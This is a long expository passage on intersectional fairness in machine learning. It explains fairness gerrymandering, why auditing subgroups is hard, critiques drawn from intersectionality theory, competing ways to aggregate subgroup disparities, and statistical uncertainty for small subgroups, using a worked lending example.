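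Legislators have gone further than the court. Spain passed a law in 2022 that explicitly covers intersectional discrimination, and the EU's 2023 pay transparency directive covers pay discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds. Roy and colleagues cite a 2015 Eurobarometer survey in which about a quarter of reported discrimination involved more than one ground.

### Fairness gerrymandering

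Computer scientists usually call the lender's problem fairness gerrymandering, a name introduced by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In elections, gerrymandering means drawing district boundaries to get a desired result. In fairness gerrymandering, a classifier looks fair on each protected group but badly violates the same criterion on some combination of them.

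In one example, race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split in a population. A classifier gives the positive label only to black men and white women. It selects 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black people and 50% of white people, but no black women or white men.

This disadvantage can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose younger women tend to have short credit histories, so the lender cannot easily tell which of them will repay. If a training algorithm must accept 80% of creditworthy women with as few mistakes as possible, it will accept nearly all of the creditworthy older women, whom it can judge well, and only as many younger women as it needs to reach 80%. The constraint applies only to women as a whole, so it does not limit how acceptances are split between older and younger women.

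Kearns and colleagues propose requiring fairness in a large collection of subgroups at once. They describe each subgroup by a function g that takes a person's protected attributes and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so choosing the subgroups means choosing a class of functions. One such class contains the conjunctions, such as "woman and younger". Another contains the linear threshold functions, which compute a weighted sum of a person's attributes and include everyone whose sum reaches a cut-off. This class also works for numerical attributes, such as exact age, for which there is no finite list of combinations.

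The class of subgroups cannot include every possible subgroup, because any classifier that makes mistakes would then be unfair to the people it is wrong about. For example, the 80 creditworthy applicants the lender refuses could be treated as a subgroup with a true positive rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data.

They avoid it by defining subgroups only through protected attributes and by limiting the flexibility of the class of functions that define them. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the functions in a class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. For linear threshold functions of 18 attributes, it is 19. If the dataset is large compared with the VC dimension, the gaps in the data are close to those in the population for every sufficiently large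 subgroup in the class.

### Why the unfair subgroup is hard to find

An auditor can check four subgroups by hand and 2,592 by computer. But 50 binary attributes define about a thousand trillion subgroups, so the auditor needs a way to find the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a well-known learning problem. Suppose that a classifier accepts half of the population, and that a subgroup containing a share α of the people has an acceptance rate of ½ + β. Consider a rule that guesses "accepted" for members of the subgroup and "refused" for everyone else. It is right with probability

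½ + 2αβ

In the example with race and gender, black men are a quarter of the population and the classifier selects all of them, so α = ¼ and β = ½. A rule predicting that the classifier selects only black men is right about three quarters of the people and wrong only about white women. The reverse also holds. If some rule based on protected attributes predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin toss, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out have an unusual acceptance rate. Finding an unfair subgroup therefore amounts to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, even if only slightly better than chance. Auditing false positive rates works the same way, using only the people whose true label is negative.

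Computer scientists already knew that this learning problem, called weak agnostic learning, is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes. So for conjunctions, linear threshold functions and curved boundaries given by polynomials, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the unfair subgroup in every population. These results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm.

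Real populations may be easier to audit than the worst case. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) gives an efficient method for linear threshold subgroups whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in several dimensions). If the boundary may lie anywhere, the paper shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit even for Gaussian data.

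In practice, auditors search for unfairly treated subgroups with ordinary learning methods such as regression, which aren't guaranteed to find them. If the search finds a subgroup with a large gap, that proves the classifier is unfair to that subgroup in the data, whatever method was used. But finding no such subgroup doesn't prove that the classifier is fair, because the search may have missed one.

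### From communities to people

Kearns and colleagues tested whether gerrymandering happens outside invented examples, using a dataset of 1,994 US communities that combines census, police and crime records from the 1990s. The task is to predict whether a community is in the top 30% for violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, mostly the racial make-up of residents and police and the average incomes of racial groups. A false positive is a community that the classifier wrongly marks as high-crime.

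They first trained a classifier for marginal fairness. Splitting each of the 18 attributes at its mean gave 36 groups, and after 13 rounds of training the false positive rate of every group was within 0.03 of the overall rate. They then searched the linear threshold subgroups and found one that contained 67% of the communities. They report its false positive rate as 0.26 higher than the overall rate, "a 61% increase". The subgroup consisted roughly of communities with a relatively high share of Black or Hispanic police officers or a relatively low share of Asian officers.

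The size of this gap is doubtful. If the gap of 0.26 is a 61% increase, the overall false positive rate was about 0.43. Since 70% of the communities are not high-crime, false positives alone would produce an error rate of 30%, which is no better than always predicting low crime. But Kearns and colleagues describe the classifier's error as not far above the best possible, which was about 11%. The numbers would fit if 0.26 was the subgroup's own false positive rate, 61% above an overall rate of 0.16. The gap would then be 10 points, still more than three times the largest gap among the 36 groups.

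The experiment is also limited as evidence about people because each record is a community. A "protected attribute" here means something like the percentage of residents who are Black, and the subgroup is a set of places. Kearns and colleagues trained and audited on the same records, so they did not test whether the gap would appear in new data.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, Kearns, Neel and colleagues, added three datasets about people: 2,053 law school records, 2,021 census records of adults and 396 student records. Their protected attributes include race, age and gender. On the communities data and two of the three new datasets, training for marginal fairness left much more subgroup unfairness than training for subgroup fairness directly. On the law school data, training for marginal fairness came close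 to achieving subgroup fairness as well. The law school data have few protected attributes, but this does not explain the exception, because the census data have even fewer and showed a large difference.

The subgroup disparities were sometimes small. On the student records, marginal training achieved a best value of 0.002 on a measure that multiplies a subgroup's gap by its size. This could be, for example, a 2-point gap in a subgroup making up a tenth of the records. These results were also measured on the training data. They support checking subgroups, but they do not suggest that every marginally fair classifier seriously disadvantages one.

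The best-known evidence about people comes from three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested in 2018. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, reports error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women, 0.7% to 12.0% for Black men and 1.7% to 7.1% for white women. Even the lowest rate for Black women exceeds the sum of the highest rates for the other two groups, so the disadvantage is more than additive. But checking race and gender separately would have revealed a gap on each, so this is dilution, as with the headscarf ban, and not cancellation.

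### What Crenshaw meant

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. One case she discussed was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which Black women sued over seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they were laid off first. The court noted that General Motors had hired women in those years, though they were white, and refused to let the plaintiffs combine a race claim with a sex claim.

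The court in effect made a marginal check, and a table of subgroups would have exposed the problem. But some critics argue that computer scientists who split groups into subgroups have missed Crenshaw's point. Kong, a philosopher, says that intersectionality is about how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism work together, while the fairness literature treats it as combining columns of data. On this view, Black women are disadvantaged by how a society organised by race and gender treats them, not simply by having two attributes.

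Kong uses the face data as an example. The systems did badly on Black women partly because the training images showed mostly white people and men. Kong suggests that this happened because the people who collected the images thought of white men as typical humans, and because technology companies employed few people likely to notice. A table of error rates doesn't show these causes, so an engineer who has only the table might equalise the rates and leave the hiring and the data collection as they were.

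Kong's other objection concerns which subgroups to include. An auditor could keep adding attributes, such as class, sexuality and disability, until each subgroup is one person. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a summary of Kong's argument on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls this an infinite regress. If the auditor stops earlier, the choice of where to stop may hide a disadvantaged subgroup, which is gerrymandering again.

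*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that cite scholarship on intersectionality. Most of them reduced intersectionality to fairness metrics for demographic subgroups and included little discussion of social context. Those that discussed power mostly focused on power within the development of AI systems.

Many of the people these critics have in mind would accept part of this criticism. Himmelreich and colleagues, who work on the statistics of small subgroups, accept that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating properties of models. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) derive their metrics from scholarship on interlocking systems of power. Among the critics, Kong does not want researchers to stop using categories, and Ovalle and colleagues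 say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright.

The reply, which is also used to defend recording race, is that people must notice a disadvantage before they can explain it. Kong's own account of the face data starts from error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found by splitting people into subgroups. This supports using subgroup measures to find problems, but it does not show that a classifier with equal rates is fair to women of color.

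The regress is harder to answer. Limiting the VC dimension stops the splitting, but for statistical reasons unrelated to who suffers discrimination. In the communities experiment, this produced a subgroup defined mainly by the racial make-up of police forces, which no law protects and few people would recognise as a group. A list of legal grounds also stops the splitting, but the list in EU law leaves out class. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, share Kong's worry that limiting the subgroups to make computation easier can be a form of gerrymandering, and they recommend involving more of the people affected in the choice. The lender could ask refused applicants what they think counted against them before deciding which columns to combine.

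## How are differences across many subgroups combined into one measure?

The lender's four subgroups have four selection rates and four true positive rates. An auditor who wants to report one number, or hold the lender to one tolerance, has to decide how to combine them. Roy and colleagues write this step as

F(SG) = ⊙({F(sg) : sg ∈ SG})

Here F(sg) is the difference measured for one subgroup sg, SG is the collection of subgroups, and ⊙ is an operator, meaning a rule such as "take the largest" or "add them up" that turns many numbers into one. A simple choice for F(sg) is the subgroup's distance from the overall selection rate of 44%:

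| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Distance from 44% | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 0.2 | 30% | 14 points | 0.028 |
| Older women | 0.2 | 40% | 4 points | 0.008 |
| Younger men | 0.3 | 53.3% | 9.3 points | 0.028 |
| Older men | 0.3 | 46.7% | 2.7 points | 0.008 |

The largest distance is 14 points, the sum is 30 and the average is 7.5. The distances must be absolute values, because signed distances weighted by subgroup size always add up to zero.

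Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant was born on an odd or an even date, and that this doesn't affect the results. There are now eight subgroups, two copies of each old one. The largest distance is still 14 and the average is still 7.5, but the sum has doubled to 60. Sums therefore grow with the number of attributes, which makes them hard to compare between audits. Averages can be small even when one subgroup is treated badly. If one of 2,592 subgroups is 40 points from the overall rate and the rest are close to it, the average is a few hundredths of a point. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses an average but counts only the statistically significant part of each subgroup's gap, so chance differences add little.

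Most measures take the maximum difference across subgroups, on the reasoning that a classifier is only as fair as its treatment of the worst-off subgroup. They differ mainly in how they adjust each difference before taking the maximum.

### Weighting each subgroup by its size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each distance by the subgroup's share of the population. A classifier meets their criterion, statistical parity subgroup fairness, if for every subgroup

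P(sg) × |P(ŷ = +) − P(ŷ = + | sg)| ≤ ε

The weight keeps very small subgroups from deciding the result, so the criterion can cover a huge collection of subgroups. The last column of the table gives the lender's scores. The largest is 0.028, for both younger women and younger men, although the women's rate is 14 percentage points from the overall rate and the men's is only 9.3. The score is easiest to read as a head count. At the overall rate of 44%, the lender would accept 88 younger women instead of 60, and 132 younger men instead of 160. Both differences are 28 people, which is 0.028 of all applicants.

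Weighting each group's gap by its share of the population tends to give large groups higher scores. Women as a whole are 9 points below the overall rate, but they score 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, more than any of the four subgroups, and men score the same. Splitting everyone by odd and even birth dates would halve every subgroup's score, cutting the largest from 0.028 to 0.014, without changing any decisions. An auditor therefore has to check the whole groups as well as the smallest subgroups, as Foulds and colleagues point out. That means checking eight groups for the lender, and 59,048 with ten binary attributes, compared with 1,024 subgroups at the finest level.

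Roy and colleagues mainly object that the criterion ignores the true labels, so equalizing selection rates may mean accepting many people who will not repay. A lender that accepted exactly the 400 creditworthy applicants would score 0.030 on each of the four subgroups and 0.060 on women. By this measure, it would be less fair than the present classifier, which makes 200 mistakes.

Kearns and colleagues have a second criterion, false positive subgroup fairness, which makes the same comparison among people whose true label is negative:

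P(sg, y = −) × |P(ŷ = + | y = −) − P(ŷ = + | y = −, sg)| ≤ ε

Differences in base rates no longer count against the classifier. The lender accepts 20% of the people who are not creditworthy in every subgroup, so it scores 0. The score does not reflect the creditworthy younger women it refuses. The criterion suits cases where the positive label is harmful, such as "will reoffend". Roy and colleagues add that each subgroup's weight comes from the data, so a dataset that under-represents a subgroup also shrinks that subgroup's score.

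For loans, the natural counterpart puts y = + in place of y = − throughout:

| Subgroup | Creditworthy members, as a share of all applicants | True positive rate | Distance from 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 0.05 | 60% | 20 points | 0.010 |
| Older women | 0.05 | 100% | 20 points | 0.010 |
| Younger men | 0.15 | 86.7% | 6.7 points | 0.010 |
| Older men | 0.15 | 73.3% | 6.7 points | 0.010 |

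All four subgroups score 0.010, although their true positive rates range from 60% to 100%. The scores are equal because the measure counts people, and each subgroup has ten more or ten fewer true positives than it would at the overall rate.

The weighted score does not reflect the difference between a creditworthy younger woman's 40% risk of refusal and a creditworthy older man's 27% risk at all. One could defend this result because the lender refuses ten more younger women and ten more older men than it would at a uniform 80% approval rate, and each of those twenty people is denied the same loan.

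### Dividing the highest rate by the lowest

Foulds and colleagues drop the weight and compare subgroups with one another. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome c (here, accepting and refusing) and every pair of subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(ŷ = c | sgᵢ) / P(ŷ = c | sgⱼ) ≤ e^ε

The ε here bounds the logarithm of a ratio, so it is not on the same scale as the tolerances above. To find the smallest ε that works, the auditor divides the highest subgroup probability of each outcome by the lowest, takes the logarithm, and keeps the larger result. For the lender, this gives ln(0.533/0.30) = 0.575 for acceptances and ln(0.70/0.467) = 0.405 for refusals. So ε is 0.575, which means younger men are 1.78 times as likely as younger women to get a loan.

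The definition grew out of the four-fifths rule, which corresponds to ε = ln(1/0.8) = 0.223. It is stricter than the rule because it also covers refusals. A lender with acceptance rates of 90% and 72% just meets the four-fifths rule, but its ε is 1.03 because its refusal rates are 10% and 28%.

The form of the inequality comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits what anyone can learn about a person from published results. Before an outsider knows the lender's decision, the odds that an applicant is a younger man rather than a younger woman are 300 to 200, or 1.5. Once the outsider learns that the lender accepted the applicant, the odds are 160 to 60, or 2.67. The decision multiplies the odds by 1.78, or e^0.575, and no decision by this lender can change the odds between two subgroups by a larger factor.

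Differential fairness also doesn't need separate entries for whole groups. Because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, the group's ε can't exceed the subgroups' ε. For the lender, ε is 0.357 for sex alone and 0 for age alone.

Like statistical parity, the definition ignores the true labels, and the lender with perfect foresight would again do worse, with an ε of ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.693. Foulds and colleagues accept this deliberately. They argue that differences in measured merit often result from racism, sexism and poverty, so a classifier that reproduces them is not neutral. For people who disagree, they offer a second measure that subtracts the ε of the true labels from the ε of the classifier. For the lender this is 0.575 − 0.693 = −0.118, so its decisions are less unequal than the recorded outcomes. Which measure an auditor should care about depends on why half of the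 men and a quarter of the women are creditworthy, and neither measure identifies the cause.

Ratios also fail when an outcome never happens in some subgroup. If the auditor applies the definition only to creditworthy applicants, she finds that the lender refuses 40% of the younger women and none of the older women, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every count. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows that when data are scarce and there are many subgroups, this constant almost determines the result.

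Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, propose a more flexible ratio that works with any rate. They divide the lowest subgroup's rate by the highest. Roy and colleagues subtract the result from one, so that 0 means equality:

1 − min P(E | sg, C) / max P(E | sg, C)

E and C are the event and condition of the general measure. The lender's score for selection rates is 1 − 0.30/0.533 = 0.44, which carries the same information as its ε of 0.575. Its score for true positive rates is 1 − 0.60/1 = 0.40, which shows a disparity that the weighted scores obscured.

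The measure depends on only two subgroups and gives no information about the ones in between, as Roy and colleagues object. The lender could also improve its score by treating the best-placed subgroup worse. If it accepted 87% of creditworthy older women instead of all of them, its score would fall from 0.40 to 0.31 without one more loan to a younger woman. Ghosh and colleagues present their approach as being in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice, but Rawls's principle is about how the worst-off fare, and they gain nothing from this change. (Any measure of equality has the same weakness.)

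Their own example shows how much the score depends on the event being measured. A model predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, and the event is a wrong prediction of failure for someone who passed. The rate is 6.5% for Black men and 0.24% for Asian women, so the score is 0.96, close to the worst possible. If the event is instead a correct prediction for the same people, the rates are 93.5% and 99.8%, and the score is 0.06. The example also supports combining attributes, because the model wrongly predicts failure less often for women than for men overall, but more often for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%).

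### Should small subgroups count for less?

Himmelreich and colleagues set out requirements for measures that cover many subgroups. One, which they call minimal justice, requires that the standard not be lower for some groups than for others, especially not for groups that already face injustice. Another, incentive compatibility, requires that collecting more data on a group not by itself make a model look worse, and that nobody be able to improve a score by making predictions they know to be wrong.

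Weighting by size fails the requirement of minimal justice. If one subgroup is ten times smaller than another, the criterion lets its distance from the overall rate be ten times larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. With a tolerance of 0.03, which the lender's four subgroups pass, even larger subgroups can go unprotected. The lender could refuse every member of some subgroup of 60 people, and the subgroup would still pass with a score of 0.06 × 0.44 = 0.026, as long as the overall rate stayed at 44%.

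Foulds and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority's share of the population is p, the weighted score is 0.7 × p × (1 − p). That is 0.175 when the minority is half of the population and 0.007 when it is 1%, while differential fairness gives ε = ln 8 = 2.08 in both cases. They also trained an ordinary classifier on census records to predict high incomes. Its weighted score was only 0.041, but its ε was 1.65, which means that one subgroup was about five times as likely as another to get one of the two predictions.

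The same weight, the subgroup's share of the data, also causes the problem with incentives. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data. Its weighted gap in accuracy is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If an auditor collects more records until the subgroup makes up 20% of the data, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The paper gives 0.014, which would be right for a share of 2%.) At any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.14, the extra data change the model's rating from fair to unfair, although the model is the same. The example keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but it would fall as the subgroup's share grew. Accounting for this gives a score of about 0.11, and the conclusion still holds.

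They also tested this on benchmark datasets, training models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a small subgroup's records while keeping everyone else's. In two of the four datasets they describe in detail, the weighted score rose for every small subgroup as they added its records back. In the other two it rose, at least at first, for nearly all the small subgroups. When they varied the size of the whole dataset instead, the score stayed flat or fell as the data grew.

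This last result suggests a way to remove the incentive to under-sample. In the definition of Kearns and colleagues, the weight is the subgroup's share of the population, which extra sampling does not alter. An auditor who knows that share from a census can use it in place of the share in her sample. Small subgroups would still be held to a lower standard.

The case for the weight is statistical. Multiplying out the criterion gives

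P(sg) × |P(ŷ = +) − P(ŷ = + | sg)| = |P(sg) × P(ŷ = +) − P(sg, ŷ = +)|

Every probability on the right is a share of the whole population, so the auditor can estimate it from her entire sample. If a sample of 1,000 contains ten members of a subgroup, accepting one more of them changes the subgroup's selection rate by 10 percentage points but its weighted score by only about 0.001. The guarantee of Kearns and colleagues, based on the VC dimension, therefore needs only one large sample for all subgroups in a class, whereas the guarantee that Foulds and colleagues prove for their unweighted measure needs a large enough sample from each subgroup.

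Later researchers have kept the weight for this reason. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that many subgroups are too small to give a reliable rate. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an extreme example from clustering, which sorts people into groups without using labels. With two clusters of equal size, a subgroup of one person falls entirely into one of them, so its unweighted gap is 1, the largest possible, no matter how good the clustering is. Weighting reduces this gap to 1/n in a dataset of n people.

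This defence seems right about estimation but shows less about fairness than it may appear to. A tiny subgroup's weighted score is easy to estimate largely because the weight keeps it near zero, whatever happens to the subgroup's members. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, could still accept the weight on ethical grounds.

An auditor can set two separate limits instead of multiplying the two numbers. Kearns and colleagues describe the weight as standing for two such limits, a minimum size below which a subgroup does not count and a maximum distance for the others. If the limits were, say, at least 5% of applicants and at most 10 points, the lender would fail on younger women, and readers would know exactly whom the audit leaves out.

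### Can separate checks limit the combined one?

Checking one attribute at a time takes far less data than checking every combination, but the separate results do not generally limit how large the combined difference can be. The lender's true positive rates do not differ between the sexes or between the age bands, but they differ by 40 points between subgroups. Molina and Loiseau note that in the experiments of Kearns and colleagues, unfairness on single attributes and on subgroups was sometimes unrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal.

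They prove that a ceiling exists under two conditions. The protected attributes must be independent of each other in the population, and they must also be independent among people who receive the same decision. Then a subgroup's selection rate follows from the groups' rates:

P(ŷ = + | woman, younger) = P(ŷ = + | woman) × P(ŷ = + | younger) / P(ŷ = +)

In this best case, rates multiply across attributes, so the logarithms of their ratios add up, and the ε for the subgroups is at most the sum of the ε values for each attribute. The gap between subgroups can still be large. If a classifier just meets the four-fifths rule on each of ten attributes, the lowest subgroup rate could be 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the highest.

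The lender meets one of the conditions, since half of each sex is younger, but not the other, because younger people make up 43% of the women it accepts and 53% of the men. As a result, the formula overestimates the share of younger women it accepts, predicting 35% when the actual share is 30%. The two separate values add up to 0.357 (0.357 + 0), but the true ε is 0.575.

Molina and Loiseau say that these conditions almost never hold, so they also prove a weaker result that needs neither. Pick a decision at random, then two people who received it, and compare how likely that decision was in their two subgroups. For all but a fraction δ of such comparisons, the logarithm of the ratio is at most

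(the sum for single attributes) + 2√2 × s* / √δ

where s* measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions and is zero when they do. For the lender s* is about 0.084. With δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.357 + 0.75 = 1.11, so in nine comparisons out of ten one subgroup is at most three times as likely as the other to get the decision. The table of selection rates already shows that the ratio is never above 1.78.

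Molina and Loiseau tested the bounds on 1990 US census records, using eight protected attributes at a time, and found them loose and "not very effective". Adding up the single-attribute values came reasonably close to the true figure on those data. On artificial populations in which combinations of attributes had random effects, however, the sum stayed close to zero while the true unfairness did not. The sum therefore works when disadvantages accumulate across attributes but misses unfairness when they cancel. As a compromise, Molina and Loiseau propose merging attributes wherever there is enough data. A lender with eight attributes could treat sex and age as one attribute with four values, measure its unfairness directly, and add the values for the other six.

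Whether to allow a fraction δ of exceptions is disputed. Molina and Loiseau argue that a classifier which discriminates against one person in a thousand might count as fair to an extent, and that the company could compensate that person. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that a measure based on equality should not set equality aside for a few people. If those few all belong to one subgroup, the measure again overlooks a small minority.

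### Comparing who is accepted with who is refused

An auditor can also compare each subgroup's share of the accepted applicants with its share of the refused ones. Younger women are 13.6% of the applicants the lender accepts and 25% of those it refuses, a gap of 11.4 points. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, a measure from 2025, is the largest such gap over every group and subgroup that a list of attribute values can describe. For this lender it is 14.6 points, which is the gap for women as a whole, who are 31.8% of the accepted and 46.4% of the refused. The gap for men is the same size.

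When unfairness is measured as a distance between two populations, the subgroup gaps can again be combined in different ways. Total variation, a standard statistical distance, adds up the gaps of the smallest subgroups, and the data it needs grow exponentially. Another distance takes only the largest gap among the smallest subgroups, which are the hardest to measure. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy takes the largest gap among subgroups of all sizes, and the data it needs grow only linearly. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) applies distances to the whole distribution of a model's outputs. These distances detect when two subgroups have equal selection rates at one cut-off but very different scores on either side of it. The method covers only chosen sets of subgroups that are not too small, which keeps the comparison manageable.

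*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that a subgroup's gap in this sense equals its size-weighted score divided by P(ŷ = +) × P(ŷ = −). For women this is 0.036 / (0.44 × 0.56) = 0.146. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is always worst under both measures, though their values can differ widely.

In this equation the gap can't exceed 1, so the size-weighted score can't exceed P(ŷ = +) × P(ŷ = −). An employer that hires 1% of its applicants will score below 0.01 even if it never hires a woman, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.01. The gap between hired and rejected applicants doesn't have this limit, so it is the better number to report when selection is rare.

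Either measure requires a search for the worst subgroup, which Kearns and colleagues showed to be intractable in the worst case. Němeček and colleagues search with a mixed-integer solver, a general program for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each attribute value has a variable that is 1 if the value is part of the subgroup's description and 0 if it is not. The solver discards sets of descriptions once it has shown that none of them describes a worse subgroup than the worst found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no worse subgroup exists in the data, but this may take exponentially long.

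They tested the method on 2018 census data for California, auditing the recorded outcomes as if a perfect classifier had produced them. One of the five datasets has 12 protected attributes, which can describe 56 million subgroups. For subgroups defined by combinations of values, such as "woman and younger", the solver found the worst one in samples of 50,000 people and proved it was the worst. For subgroups defined by linear thresholds, the solver ran out of time before it could prove this, but the subgroups it found were notably worse off than those found by GerryFair, a heuristic auditing program based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. An auditor relying on GerryFair could therefore certify a classifier as fair within a tolerance that the classifier actually exceeds.

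## How far can a measured difference be trusted when subgroups are small?

A search through millions of subgroups will always find a worst one, even if the classifier treats everyone alike, because some small subgroup will have done badly in the sample by chance. So far the lender's 1,000 applicants have been the entire population, so there was no sampling error. A real auditor has only a sample, and she usually wants to know how the classifier treats similar people in general. The sample shows that the lender refused 20 creditworthy younger women, but it gives only an estimate of how the lender will treat future applicants.

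### Nine women in the Adult data

The Adult dataset, one of the most widely used for testing fairness methods, has about 45,000 usable census records. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Roy and colleagues split the records by race, sex and age, with two values for each. The subgroup of older white men has 22,856 people, about 8,600 of them in the positive class. The subgroup of younger Black women has 555 people, 9 of them in the positive class.

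A classifier's true positive rate for younger Black women therefore changes by 11 points with each high earner it recognises. Recognising five of the nine gives a rate of 56%, and recognising six gives 67%. One high earner among older white men changes that subgroup's rate by about a hundredth of a point. The selection rate for younger Black women is less sensitive to single predictions, because all 555 women count towards it.

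### An interval around a rate

The usual way to express the uncertainty in a rate is its standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population. For a rate p measured on n people it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The lender accepted 30 of 50 creditworthy younger women, so p is 0.6 and the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, from about 46% to 74%. If auditors drew many samples and built such an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

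The formula fails for the older women. The lender accepted all 50, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That would mean the lender never refuses a creditworthy older woman, but 50 acceptances are too few to show this. A lender that refuses one in twenty creditworthy older women would still accept all 50 about 8% of the time.

The uncertainty in a gap comes from the uncertainty in both rates. The lender accepted 130 of 150 creditworthy younger men, a rate 26.7 points higher than for younger women, and the 95% interval for this gap runs from 12 to 41 points. If the auditor had only a tenth of the data, with 3 of 5 women and 13 of 15 men accepted, the gap would still be 26.7 points, but the interval would run from −20 to 73. If the lender had picked the 4 people it refused in this smaller sample at random, at least two of them would have been women a quarter of the time.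 With the full data, the probability of a gap at least this large in favor of men would be less than one in a thousand if refusals were random.

### Why summary measures overstate disparity

For most measures, sampling errors inflate the measured disparity on average when many subgroups are combined into one number. Even if every subgroup has the same true rate, sampling pushes some observed rates up and others down, and a measure such as the highest rate minus the lowest counts both movements as disparity. Because this measure can't fall below zero, no negative values offset the overestimates.

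Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six summary measures of disparity, including the largest distance from the average and the ratio of the best rate to the worst. In simulations, they split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. For example, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80%, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically be nearly 30 percentage points apart.

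The number of groups therefore affects the result even when the classifier does not change. A company that compares its model's accuracy across 15 age groups and 40 languages will probably find more disparity by language because each language has fewer people. Splitting the lender's subgroups by odd and even birth dates has the same effect. In a sample, the largest distance from the overall rate can only stay the same or grow, because at least one part of each subgroup must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole subgroup.

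For one measure, the variance of the group rates, Lum and colleagues can calculate the error exactly:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the last term. The lender's four true positive rates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 17.2 points, which the correction lowers to 16.7. With a tenth of the data, the correction lowers it from 17.2 to 11.2. Even 11.2 is probably too high, because the standard error formula again gives zero for the older women. No such simple correction exists for maxima, which most of the subgroup measures use.

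Auditors often compute an interval for a summary measure by bootstrapping: they draw many new samples from their data, with replacement, and recompute the measure on each. This adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with different true rates and found that 95% intervals built from the corrected variance contained the true value only 60% to 68% of the time. When all groups had the same true rate, the intervals never contained the true value. After both layers of noise were subtracted, the intervals contained it 93% to 99.7% of the time.

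They then trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared its true positive rate across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, so an auditor would have confidently reported a disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero for both attributes. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test records, or about 15 people.

### Who has to prove what

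An interval from −20 to 73 points does not show whether the lender is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to decide what to conclude in the meantime, both based on hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be improbable under that assumption.

The optimist assumes that the model is fair until the data prove otherwise, while the pessimist assumes that it is unfair until the data prove it fair. Both check whether every subgroup meets a minimum standard c, such as a true positive rate of 75%, rather than whether all subgroups fare equally, so a lender cannot improve its result by treating the best-placed subgroup worse.

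The optimist calls the lender unfair if, for some subgroup, even the upper end of the interval is below c. The pessimist calls it fair only if the lower end is above c for every subgroup. Each can turn this into a score by finding the highest c at which the lender still passes. Using the paper's one-sided margin of 1.64 standard errors and ignoring for now that there are four tests, the lender's scores are:

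| | All 400 creditworthy applicants | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: highest standard the data do not rule out | 71% | 92% |
| Pessimist: highest standard the data support | 49% | 24% |

With a standard of 75%, the optimist judges the lender unfair on the full data but not after nine tenths of the data are removed. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's approach can reward an organisation for choosing to "look the other way". Their experiments on 18 benchmark datasets did not show this, because the optimist's score tended to rise as they added people from the critical subgroup. But they retrained the model each time and scored it partly on people it had trained on, so the model's accuracy on that subgroup would have tended to rise anyway.

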